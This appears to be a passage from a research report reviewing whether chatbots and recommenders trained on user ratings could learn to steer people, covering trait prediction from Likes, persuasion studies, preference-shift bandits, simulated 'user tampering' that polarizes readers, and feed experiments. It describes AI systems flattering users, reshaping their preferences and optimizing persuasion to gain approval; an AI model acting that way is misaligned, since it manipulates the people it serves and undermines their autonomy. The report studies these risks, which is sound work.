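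Long before chatbots became popular, researchers used Facebook Likes to study how much a model can learn about a person from yes-or-no signals. A Like is a single click on a page about a band, a brand or a hobby. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior*, collected the Likes of about 58,000 volunteers who had also answered questionnaires. They trained simple statistical models to predict the answers from the Likes.

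Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. It distinguished gay from straight men 88% of the time, and Black from white Americans 95% of the time. Few of these predictions relied on obvious clues. Most gay users, for example, had not liked pages about being gay.

*Computer-Based Personality Judgments Are More Accurate Than Those Made by Humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared such predictions with the judgments of people who knew the user. The computer's estimate of someone's personality was more accurate than a work colleague's with 10 Likes, a friend's with 70, a family member's with 150 and a spouse's with 300. Across all users, the computer's estimates correlated at 0.56 with people's own answers to a personality questionnaire, compared with 0.49 for their friends' estimates.

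On its own, a thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer reveals little about the user. A Like reveals more because the user chooses the page from a huge number of them. But a thumbs-up and the conversation around it together provide the two things that the Facebook researchers had to collect separately: a description of the user and a label that shows what the user rewards.

Even accurate predictions can be too weak to single out a small group. Suppose that a model's clues combine into a score, and that the scores of gameable and other users form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. As before, 2% of users are gameable and steering gains 20 points with them. The table shows how many of them it would pay to steer:

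| How often a gameable user scores higher than another user | Gameable users steered if a mistake costs 20 points | Gameable users steered if a mistake costs 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3% | 36% |
| 95% | 31% | 68% |

A model that could identify gameable users about as accurately as political party can be predicted would steer almost none of them if everyone else strongly disliked being steered. If the steering were mild enough that others hardly minded, the model would steer more than a third of gameable users and about 3% of everyone else. Because gameable users are a small minority, about four in five of the people it steered would not be gameable.

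Researchers dispute whether knowing someone's traits makes it easier to persuade them. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, showed Facebook ads to more than 3.5 million people. Ads that matched the audience's personality, as inferred from Likes, got up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than mismatched or untargeted ones. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected in *Field Studies of Psychologically Targeted Ads Face Threats to Internal Validity* that the comparison was not a true experiment, because Facebook's software chose who saw each ad and may have shown the ads to different kinds of people.

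Studies with language models also disagree about whether personalization makes them more persuasive. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had people debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage. But *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested political messages on 8,587 people and found that tailored ones were no more persuasive than the best general ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an experiment with nearly 77,000 participants, found that personalization mattered less than how developers had trained and prompted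 the model.

These studies mostly gave a model a fixed list of traits without showing it how to use them. Training on ratings provides that information, because the ratings show which answers work with which users, as they did for those who liked red. The studies also measured changes of opinion, whereas a chatbot trained on thumbs can earn approval without changing anyone's opinion, by telling people what they already want to hear.

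## Steering that pays off only after several steps

Users reward flattery with a thumbs-up on the answer that contains it, so an optimizer can learn to flatter by comparing the ratings of single answers. Other kinds of steering take longer to work. A chatbot could spend several messages drawing out a user's complaints about their job, and only then give a confident verdict, when the user is ready to welcome it. The early messages might even lose approval, because the user asked for advice and got questions.

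An optimizer can learn this strategy only if training gives the early messages some of the credit for a rating that arrives later. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. Ordinary RLHF credits each answer only with its own reward, so training has to treat a whole conversation as one episode for the optimizer to learn across messages.

### Finding a sequence by trial and error

Steering that pays off only after several steps can be hard to learn for the same reason that a combination lock is hard to guess. A ten-digit lock stays shut whether someone has nine digits right or none.

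Suppose a conversation has ten steps, and at each step the model chooses between two kinds of message. One sequence of choices raises approval from 60% to 80%, and every other sequence leaves it at 60%. A model that chooses at random produces that sequence in about one of every 1,024 (2¹⁰) conversations. Even a developer who knew which sequence to look for would need about 32,000 rated conversations to confirm that it raises approval.

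As with a single answer that combines several traits, the search is much easier if every part adds a little approval by itself. With ten steps that each add two points, every conversation provides evidence about all ten choices. The table applies the earlier formula to both cases:

| Steps | Rated conversations if only the full sequence raises approval | Rated conversations if every right choice adds an equal share |
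|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32,000 | 16,000 |
| 20 | 33 million | 66,000 |
| 30 | 34 billion | 148,000 |

The middle column doubles with each extra step, while the last column grows with the square of the number of steps because each step's share of the 20 points shrinks.

Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training methods, can run into the lock problem. In their simplest form, they raise the probability of every step in an episode in proportion to the episode's total reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) points out that when good sequences are hard to find by chance, the number of samples these methods need can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

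A pretrained model favors some choices over others. If it makes each right choice 80% of the time, a ten-step sequence appears in about 11% of its conversations, but at 10%, it appears in only one in ten billion. Long episodes can also make training less reliable, and Williams and colleagues' ten-step runs with simulated users were unstable.

### What one rating per conversation can teach

Several theoretical papers analyze how fast a learner can improve when every step has some effect on the final rating. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that gets one yes-or-no label at the end of each episode. One of its examples is a robot that folds a pile of clothes, where it is hard to score each arm movement but easy to check whether the clothes ended up folded.

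In one model of learning from binary ratings, each episode has a hidden score, a weighted sum of features of everything that happened in it. An S-shaped logistic curve turns this score into the probability of a positive label. The learner can observe the features but has to estimate the weights, and its goal is to collect as many positive labels as possible. A chatbot trained on one thumbs-up or thumbs-down per conversation would have the same goal.

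Under these assumptions, the algorithm avoids the exponential difficulty of the lock. Regret grows polynomially with episode length and with the square root of the number of episodes. With 100 times as many episodes, total regret is about ten times as large, so the average loss per episode falls to about a tenth. The algorithm may need an impractical amount of computation to choose its next policy. A second version avoids this under stronger assumptions but learns more slowly.

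Efroni and colleagues give the learner the sum of the rewards from all the steps instead of a yes or no. If two conversations differ only in their second message and one scores two points higher, the difference is an estimate of what that message contributed. Least squares, the method behind ordinary regression, makes such estimates for all the steps at once from many overlapping episodes. Regret again grows with the square root of the number of episodes.

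Thumbs buttons under every answer let users rate parts of a conversation separately. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) compare learning from one rating per episode with learning from one for each of several equal segments. They prove that when ratings are yes-or-no, regret can fall exponentially as the number of segments rises. Their simulations, with episodes of 100 steps, show the same rapid fall.

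The reason is that the logistic curve flattens at high scores. Suppose one strategy gives a conversation a total score of 10 and another gives it 9. The curve turns these scores into approval rates of 99.995% and 99.988%, and telling them apart would take about 218,000 rated conversations per strategy. If users instead rate ten segments of each conversation separately, with scores of 1 and 0.9 per segment, the approval rates are 73% and 71%, and about 780 conversations per strategy are enough.

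When the learner receives the actual sum of rewards for each segment, dividing an episode into more segments hardly helps. The learner gets more observations, but each covers fewer steps, and the two effects roughly cancel out when estimating the episode's total reward.

The exponential benefit matters less for steering than it might seem. Du and colleagues' learner is designed to raise the hidden score, whereas an optimizer trained on thumbs-ups can gain almost nothing more once approval reaches 99.99%. The curve is also already fairly steep at approval rates of 60% to 80%.

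In all three papers, the learner can also see which situation it is in at every step. A chatbot can see what a user writes but not what the user believes. If the early messages change a user's mind without changing what they type, the chatbot has less information for connecting those messages with the final rating.

### A learner whose goal is to shape preferences

In other models, the system's outputs change what users want, which is called a preference shift. *Influencing Bandits* (Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir, 2024) describes a system that shows each user one of two options and whose objective is to maximize the number of people who favor option 1.

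The model represents the population as an urn of balls in two colors, one for each option. When a user arrives, the chance that they favor an option equals the share of balls in that option's color. The system sees which option the user favors, shows them one of the two, and observes whether they like it. If they do, a ball for that option goes into the urn. If they don't, a ball for the other option goes in. A recommendation can therefore attract people to an option or put them off it.

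Suppose these are the approval rates:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who favor option 1 | 80% | 30% |
| Users who favor option 2 | 50% | 70% |

A system that serves everyone shows each user their favorite. People who favor option 2 dislike what they see 30% of the time, people who favor option 1 dislike what they see 20% of the time, and each dislike adds a ball for the other option. The population settles where the shifts in the two directions balance, with 30 ÷ (30 + 20), or 60%, favoring option 1.

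The system can do better by showing option 1 to people who favor option 2. They like it 50% of the time, so they add balls for option 1 at a rate of 50% instead of 30%. The balance moves to 50 ÷ (50 + 20), or 71%.

Nadkarni and colleagues prove that the best choice depends on the sum of a user's approval rates for the two options. If the sum is above 100%, it is best to show option 1. If it is below 100%, the best way to promote option 1 is to show option 2 and let the user reject it. Here the sums are 110% for people who favor option 1 and 120% for the others, so everyone sees option 1.

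The shift takes time because each new ball matters less as the urn fills. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each color, the expected share for option 1 is 67% after 900 users. In another version of the model, balls change color and their number stays fixed, so people remain equally easy to influence. The share in that version reaches 71% after 900 users.

If the system doesn't know the approval rates, it has to learn them while the population is changing. One method experiments for a while and then commits to the rule the results support. Another, called Thompson sampling, repeatedly draws a plausible set of rates from the evidence so far and acts as if they were correct. Its regret, meaning missed chances to move people towards option 1, grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, as it does for the best learners in an ordinary bandit problem. The researchers prove the same growth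 rate for the first method only when the two groups mirror each other.

In one of their examples, each group likes its favorite 90% of the time and the other option 70%. Under their formula, only about 300 of a million users are used for experiments. The system then shows everyone option 1, and the share of users who favor it approaches 87.5%, compared with 50% if everyone sees their favorite.

Steering is quick to learn here because the model has no credit assignment problem. The system's goal is to move the population, and each like or dislike immediately shows which way the population has moved. The system also knows which option each user favors before choosing what to show them. An optimizer trained on thumbs-ups has neither advantage.

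Steering may not even raise ratings. At the rates in the table, long-run approval is 76% if everyone sees their favorite and 71% if everyone sees option 1, so a system that maximized ratings would show people their favorites.

But suppose that people who favor option 1 approve of it 95% of the time, while those who favor option 2 approve of option 1 65% of the time and option 2 70% of the time. Showing everyone option 1 instead of their favorite then raises long-run approval from 91.4% to 92.9%, because more users come to favor option 1, and those users are easier to please. A learner that considers only the next rating would still show option 2 to users who favor it, while one that maximizes long-run approval would steer them by showing them option 1. Detecting the difference would take about 5,600 ratings of each policy, collected after the population had settled.

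### Users whose past choices shape their preferences

The urn has only two options, and people react to each in a fixed way. *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) allows much more complicated changes in preferences. A recommender repeatedly shows a user a menu of several items, and the user picks one. The probability of each pick depends on the mix of items the user has chosen before, and the recommender has to learn how. The recommender earns a reward, such as advertising revenue, for each pick.

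No algorithm is guaranteed to approach the results of the best fixed rule for choosing menus, even if it knows exactly how the user's preferences change. The best rule may require committing early to one kind of content, and by the time the algorithm learns this from the rewards, the user's history may be too long for new content to offset.

Learning how preferences change can also take exponentially long. The recommender may have to observe the user after very different histories, but each new choice changes a longer history less. After 1,000 choices, raising an item's share from zero to one half takes another 1,000 choices of that item. If the recommender has to observe 40 histories that all differ from one another by that much, it needs on the order of ten million rounds.

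Learning becomes feasible if the recommender can predict the user's behavior everywhere from observations near one balanced mix of items, and if it aims for a mix it can produce with some set of menus, whatever the user has chosen before. Under these conditions, regret over *T* rounds grows roughly as *T*^(3/4). For a million rounds that is about 32,000, or 3% of the maximum reward, ignoring constants. The allowed mixes include nearly all the highly varied ones, which Agarwal and Brown see as an argument for diverse recommendations. A recommender that avoids leading people down a "rabbit hole" also avoids histories that are hard to undo.

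Users who gradually forget are easier to influence. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) models users whose recent choices shape their preferences more than old ones do. If users also come to like items roughly in proportion to how familiar the items are, the recommender can learn to guide them towards almost any mix of items. Without that kind of structure, finding the best mix that a user's preferences would sustain is computationally intractable in general, even when the recommender knows exactly how those preferences work.

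These results cover the worst cases, and a real user may change in simpler ways. They still suggest that an optimizer could learn simple preference shifts, such as a growing fondness for the familiar, much sooner than it could learn a plan that depends on a particular history.

### Training for long-run engagement

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used simulated users to test whether steering appears when a system's only goal is approval.

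In the simulation, each user's preferences are a direction on a circle, and users value an item more the closer its direction is to their own. All users start near 130 degrees. At each step, the recommender offers a selection of items and the user picks one. The user's preferences then move towards ones that are easier to satisfy, given what the user expects the recommender to offer. Users near 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly than others, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

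The researchers trained one recommender to maximize engagement at the current step and another to maximize total engagement over many steps. The many-step recommender moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The single-step recommender had the same effect, but much more weakly.

They then valued the chosen items in three ways: by the user's preferences at that moment, by the user's initial preferences, and by the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. The random recommendations stand in for natural change. The penalized versions in the last two columns trained on the sum of all three values instead of the first alone:

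| How the chosen items are valued | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Long-horizon training raised engagement by 31% over short-sighted training, and the resulting recommender would have ranked first on engagement alone. But the items users ended up choosing had no value according to their initial preferences.

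The penalty prevented the most extreme shifts, but it also reduced engagement for the long-horizon recommender by 30%, to below that of the short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues describe this as a slight drop, but a company that competes for users might disagree. The penalty also discourages harmless changes, such as a user developing a taste for opera because of a good recommendation.

A real developer can't look up users' preferences, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from the simulated users' past choices. Training the penalized recommender against this model worked almost as well, with a sum of 15.52. The model's estimate for the unpenalized long-horizon recommender was too high, at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but still lower than its estimate for the penalized one. The method requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, which would be harder to get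 right for real people.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a more elaborate strategy, found in a simulation of political news. A recommender shows a user 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. A strongly left-wing user at first clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more partisan, which raises their chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

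The recommender sees how many articles it has shown from each source and how many the user has clicked, but it has no direct information about the user's opinions. It used Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward from each action in each situation. With left-wing users, it settled on a strategy in three stages:

- For roughly the first quarter of the articles, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing ones, and the clicks revealed the user's leanings.
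- In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, which few of these users clicked but which made them more partisan.
- In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing articles, which the users now clicked more often.

It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't polarize centrists, so it showed them what they liked. The same stages appeared with kinds of users that were absent from training.

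Each right-wing article shown to the strongly left-wing user reduces expected clicks by 0.3, so eight of them reduce expected clicks by 2.4. If eight were enough to raise the user's click rate to the maximum, every later left-wing article would gain 0.35 expected clicks. Seven of those later articles would make up for the loss, well before the end of the session.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this behavior "user tampering" and test for it by comparing the policy a system learns with the one the same training would produce if recommendations could not change users' preferences. If the two policies ever make different recommendations, the system is exploiting its influence. Researchers can train both policies in a simulation, but they can't stop recommendations from influencing real users, so there they would have to estimate the second policy.

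The long-term strategy of polarizing users earned only slightly more reward than a crude one that recommended ten articles at random and then kept showing whichever source had received the most clicks. The crude strategy's random phase also polarized users a little by accident. But repeated training runs kept producing the long-term strategy, so even a small advantage in reward can determine what a system learns.

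Both research teams designed their simulations so that shifting preferences would increase reward. Carroll and colleagues say so. Kasirzadeh and Evans greatly simplified the findings on polarization that inspired their rule, and they chose a basic form of Q-learning because it provably finds the best policy with enough training. These results therefore show what long-horizon training can lead to, but not how many ratings that would take with real users.

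### When short-sighted training fails to stay short-sighted

A developer could try to avoid such steering by rewarding each answer only for its own rating. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether this works reliably. They call an incentive hidden if the learner doesn't pick up on it, even though acting on it would raise performance. A short-sighted learner may leave users' preferences alone because the benefit of changing them arrives too late to affect its training.

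Their simplest test is a game in which the learner's last move affects its next reward:

| Previous move | Reward for taking now | Reward for investing now |
|---|---|---|
| Took | −0.5 | −1 |
| Invested | 0.5 | 0 |

Taking earns 0.5 more than investing right away, whatever the previous move was. But it also lowers the next reward by 1, so a learner that always invests averages 0 and one that always takes averages −0.5. A truly short-sighted learner should always take. Investing corresponds to giving up some approval now to change the user.

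Basic short-sighted learners almost always passed the test. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains several copies of a learner in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Copies that happened to invest had better results by the time of the comparison, so they were the ones copied, even though the reward and the short-sighted training within each copy stayed the same.

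A similar selection could happen at a chatbot company that trains each version of its model only on ratings of single answers but keeps whichever version has the highest approval after a month. This would favor any version whose early answers happen to make users easier to please later, even though no single update rewarded that effect.

Q-learning with no weight on future rewards failed even without an outer round of selection. In three out of five runs, it kept investing 80% to 90% of the time because of a misleading correlation. The learner usually repeated its last move, so it mostly experienced investing just after it had invested, when rewards were higher, and taking just after it had taken, when they were lower. Investing therefore looked about as good as taking, although it always gave a lower immediate reward.

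The researchers' remedy, context swapping, regularly moves each learner to a different copy of the environment, so the later benefits of a learner's actions go to whichever learner takes its place. For a chatbot, this would mean regularly assigning users to different versions of the model. In the simple tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of the basic learners, with a few exceptions. It did not work well in a more realistic simulation of a news site, where articles changed readers' interests and readers' level of interest affected how often they returned.

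In that simulation, basic training also changed readers' interests and the mix of people who used the site, but population-based training changed both faster. Among recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, population-based training also caused larger shifts than basic training at the same accuracy. Less accurate recommenders showed no such difference, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly capable to benefit from changing its audience.

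### Shifting preferences without planning to

The short-sighted recommender in Carroll and colleagues' simulation also changed its users, although its training gave it no reward for doing so. This can happen whenever the answer people approve of most today also makes them like such answers more tomorrow.

Suppose a user approves of confident answers 65% of the time and candid ones 60% of the time. Each confident answer raises the approval rate for confident answers by one percentage point and lowers the rate for candid ones by the same amount. A short-sighted learner chooses confident answers because their approval rate is higher. After 15 of them, the user approves of confident answers 80% of the time and candid ones 45% of the time. The learner only had to detect the initial five-point gap, which takes about 1,470 ratings per strategy, because each confident answer then widened it. It never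 gave up immediate approval or connected a rating with an earlier message.

If confident answers had started at 55% approval instead, a short-sighted learner would have kept giving candid answers. After three confident answers, users would have approved of them more often than candid ones, but the first few would have received less approval. Short-sighted training therefore offers some protection against steering that is unpopular at first, but very little against steering that people like from the start.

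Average approval can also rise without anyone changing their mind. If users who dislike confident answers stop using the chatbot, the remaining users approve of such answers at a higher rate than the original group did, and later training uses ratings from this more receptive group.

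## Whether people's preferences and beliefs move

The simulated users in the previous section changed because the researchers wrote rules that made them change. Real people may change less easily. A chatbot can learn to gain approval by changing people only if its answers actually change them, whereas flattery can work even on someone who never changes.

Studies of this question measure four things: consumption, ratings, beliefs, and what people want when the system is absent. For example, if a film site recommends a documentary about freight trains, researchers can record whether the user watches it, how many stars they give it, how good they expect the next train documentary to be, and whether they look for films about trains a month later without the site's help.

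What people watch and how they rate it can change without a lasting change in their preferences. Someone may watch the train documentary only because it was at the top of the page, or give it an extra star because the site predicted they would love it, and have forgotten about trains by the next day. An optimizer trained on ratings is rewarded for the extra star whether or not the interest lasts. A lasting preference shift is the hardest of the four to measure, because researchers have to find people again later and ask about their preferences away from the system.

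### Ratings drift towards the number on the screen

Many recommenders show a predicted rating next to each item. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) found that people who saw the prediction while rating an item tended to rate closer to it, whether or not it was accurate. The choice of rating scale made little difference. But users could detect systems that manipulated predictions, which may limit how much a site can manipulate them.

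Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, ran three laboratory experiments on how a recommender's ratings affect people's own. In two of them, people watched a television program and rated it immediately afterwards. The recommender's rating acted as an anchor, pulling people's own ratings towards it. The pull depended on how reliable the system seemed, so people were not just echoing the last number they had seen. It was also linear, so a displayed rating twice as far off moved people's own ratings about twice as far. An optimizer can easily learn this kind of influence, because training can reach a large exaggeration in small steps that each raise ratings a little.

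A chatbot doesn't normally predict how much users will like its answers, but it can call its own advice thorough or tell users they will find it helpful. Neither study tested such remarks. If they work as anchors, they change the rating of the answer that contains them, so an optimizer could find them without the difficulties of long conversations.

A rating given right after a program can't show whether the anchor made people enjoy the program more or only report more enjoyment. The difference matters for learning what viewers like, but not for optimizing ratings.

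### The same comics in a different order

Most of the bandit results in this report assume that an option's average reward stays the same during learning. Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested this assumption on people in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023). They had crowdworkers read 50 newspaper comics in less than half an hour and rate each one from 1 to 9. The comics came from five series: one about family life, one about an office, one of standalone gags, and two about politics, one conservative and one liberal. Of the 360 people who finished, 316 passed the attention checks.

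The main test compared two groups who read exactly the same comics. The 40 people in one group rotated through the five series, while the 38 in the other read ten comics from one series before moving to the next. If preferences were fixed, each series should have received about the same average rating in both groups. The table shows how much higher the ratings were with rotation:

| Series | All readers | People who read comics daily | People who read them less often |
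|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal politics | +0.57 | −0.66 | +1.48 |
| Conservative politics | +0.45 | −0.69 | +1.27 |
| Family | +0.29 | −0.39 | +0.78 |
| Gags | +0.13 | −0.56 | +0.64 |
| Office | +0.05 | −0.65 | +0.55 |

Liu and colleagues found significant differences across all readers combined for the two political series and the family one. They concluded that preferences change even within half an hour.

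The evidence for an effect on the average reader is weaker than that suggests. The paper's confidence intervals come from resampling individual ratings, which treats ten ratings from one generous reader as if they were as informative as one each from ten readers. The reported totals imply that average ratings varied by about a point from person to person. With about 40 people per group, the standard error of the overall difference is about 0.25 points, and the difference is only 0.30. The evidence for an effect on occasional readers is stronger. Their ratings were 0.94 points higher with rotation, about three times the standard error, although the groups were small and Liu and colleagues did not assign people to be daily or occasional readers.

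People may tire of ten office jokes in a row and like them again the next day, so even a solid result here would not show that anyone's taste in comics had changed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that few people read 50 comics in one sitting, so boredom may have affected the results. But even temporary boredom violates the assumption of fixed rewards, because the rating of one comic then depends on what came before it. Variety also seemed to please one group of readers and annoy the other, which matters for an optimizer that can tell users apart.

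In exploratory comparisons, the researchers also had four bandit algorithms choose comics for other participants, and let a further group choose for themselves. One algorithm usually showed the best series so far and picked at random 10% of the time. It had one of the lowest average scores, yet 80% of its participants felt afterwards that the comics had captured their preferences well, second only to the 81% in the group that chose for itself. How much people enjoy each item is apparently different from how well they think a system captures their preferences.

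People were also much better at remembering what they had read than how they had felt about it. When shown three comics at the end, they were right about 90% of the time about whether they had read them. They were right only about 70% of the time about whether they had given a comic at least 5 out of 9, and 58% of the time in the group that read one series after another. Asking people later how much they liked an answer may therefore produce noisier ratings than asking immediately, even if it gives them time to discover the answer's faults.

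### What a recommendation does to beliefs

A recommendation can lead someone to watch a film by reminding them that it exists or by persuading them that it is good. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated these effects in an experiment on MovieLens, a noncommercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. The main analysis covers 1,006 users over about six months in 2021.

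For each user, the researchers took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them at random into three sets of 250, matched on predicted rating. The site could recommend films from only one set. It asked users how good they expected films from that set and a second set to be, and how sure they were. The third set served as a control. Being asked about a film brings it to mind without endorsing it, so the second set showed the effect of exposure alone.

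In groups of matched films where the site had asked about or recommended at least one, users watched about 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the exposure set and 3.2% of the recommendation set. In a narrower comparison, limited to films the site had asked about, recommendations raised the share watched from 1.5% to 2.7%, roughly doubling the chance that someone would watch a film they had already been reminded of.

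The effect on beliefs was much smaller. On average, a recommendation did not detectably make users surer about a film or bring their expectations closer to the site's prediction. It did so only for users who had been unsure. For those who were as unsure as the scale allowed, it brought their expectations about a twentieth of a star closer to the prediction.

These changes are too small to explain much of the extra viewing. Users were about one percentage point more likely to watch for each additional star they expected, and the most sure were about three points more likely to watch than the least sure. At those rates, the changes measured in the most uncertain users would raise the chance of watching by about 0.1 points, less than a tenth of the effect of a recommendation.

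Aridor and colleagues put more weight on beliefs than this calculation does, with good reason. A user who was fully persuaded probably watched the film, and the researchers couldn't then ask what that user expected of it, so the belief data covered the people the recommendation had failed to persuade. Recommendations also raised the share of films whose details page users visited, from 1.2% to 5.7%, and beliefs moved more among users who had looked up the details.

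Watching a film changed what people believed about similar films, but a recommendation alone did not. If the same is true elsewhere, a recommender changes tastes mainly by changing what people try. For example, someone may look for more train documentaries after watching a good one, but would learn little about trains from seeing it on a list.

Most of this influence probably serves users, since MovieLens has no films to sell and a user who learns that a film suits their taste is better informed. But the site could presumably have used the same influence to promote a worse film, at least until users stopped trusting it.

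### Three months of a different feed

Social media feeds allow much larger experiments on beliefs. Around the 2020 US election, academic researchers worked with Meta to change the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. One experiment replaced the usual ranking with one that showed the newest posts first (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*). People spent less time on both platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not change detectably.

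In *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News but Do Not Detectably Affect Beliefs or Opinions* (2023), the same team removed reshared posts from people's feeds. People saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but again their opinions did not detectably change. In *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims.

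Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about video recommendations in *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*. They built a site that looked like YouTube and showed real YouTube videos, then altered the recommendations so that some people saw a balanced selection on a political issue and others saw a slanted one. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little consistent effect on what people thought about the issue.

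Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find changes. *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic measures, and the extension moved these posts up or down. People who saw fewer of them felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder.

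In a 2023 experiment reported in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned X users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several current questions. They were about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize, and about 7 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. Their party allegiance and feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

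| What changed | Participants | Duration | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, Facebook | 23,391 | 3 months | None detected |
| Newest posts first, Instagram | 21,373 | 3 months | None detected |
| No reshared posts, Facebook | About 23,000 | 3 months | None detected |
| Fewer like-minded sources, Facebook | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected; average effects above 0.12 standard deviations unlikely |
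| Slanted video recommendations | Nearly 9,000 in four experiments | A short viewing session | Little consistent effect |
| More or fewer hostile posts, X | 1,256 | 10 days | About 2 points on a 100-point scale of warmth |
| Algorithmic feed on or off, X | 4,965 | 7 weeks | About 5 to 7 percentage points on some questions when switched on; nothing comparable when switched off |

The positive and negative results conflict less than they seem to. Piccardi and colleagues changed how much people saw of one kind of post and measured the feeling those posts were most likely to affect. The Facebook studies altered the whole feed, so changes could cancel out, as when the chronological feed showed more posts from untrustworthy sources but fewer uncivil ones. The opinions that changed on X in 2023 concerned fairly recent events, while party allegiance, which people tend to hold for years, did not change.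 The MovieLens result fits this pattern, since only people who were unsure changed their expectations.

### What a short experiment can miss

In the 2023 experiment on X, switching the algorithm off did not undo the effects of switching it on. People started following conservative activists while the algorithm was on and kept following them afterwards, so those accounts also appeared in their chronological feeds. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that an influence can outlast the system that caused it, although following an account is a setting as much as a preference.

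The Facebook results may not capture the algorithm's original effect, because most of those users had spent years with it before the researchers took it away. If it had already shaped their opinions and the pages they followed, removing it for three months might have no measurable effect. To measure the original effect, researchers would need people who had never used the algorithmic feed, and few Facebook users fit that description by 2020.

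Small effects can also add up. If a feed moves an opinion by 0.005 standard deviations a week and none of this fades, the total after three months is 0.065, well within the range that the study of like-minded sources could not exclude. After two years it is 0.52, a large effect for political persuasion. If each week's change instead fades quickly, the total stops growing early, and three months is long enough to see nearly all of it.

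An average can also hide a large effect on a few users. If 2% of users moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else moved, the average would shift by only 0.02 standard deviations, too little for the experiments to detect.

The study was also limited because it changed only some people's feeds, while their friends and the publishers competing for their attention behaved as before. If everyone's feed changed, publishers would adapt, and the conversations people have elsewhere might change too. Facebook was also unusual in late 2020. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, but Do They?* that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the comparison group wasn't seeing the ordinary algorithm.

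Finally, these feeds ranked posts largely by predicted engagement, so any effect on the political opinions the researchers measured was a side effect. The null results are good evidence that ordinary ranking doesn't quickly transform people's politics, but much weaker evidence about a system that is rewarded whenever someone changes their mind.

### A reward model for persuasion

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested personalization and also trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's opinions.

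In the three studies, adults in the UK discussed a political issue with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Before and after, people rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers trained the reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 of these conversations. For each reply, the chatbot produced at least 12 candidates and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is the best-of-N method described earlier. The chatbot's own weights did not change.

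| Chatbots | Effect without the reward model | Added by the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two open Llama models, 8 and 405 billion parameters | 7.3 points | 2.32 points |
| Proprietary models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | 9.8 points | 0.63 points |

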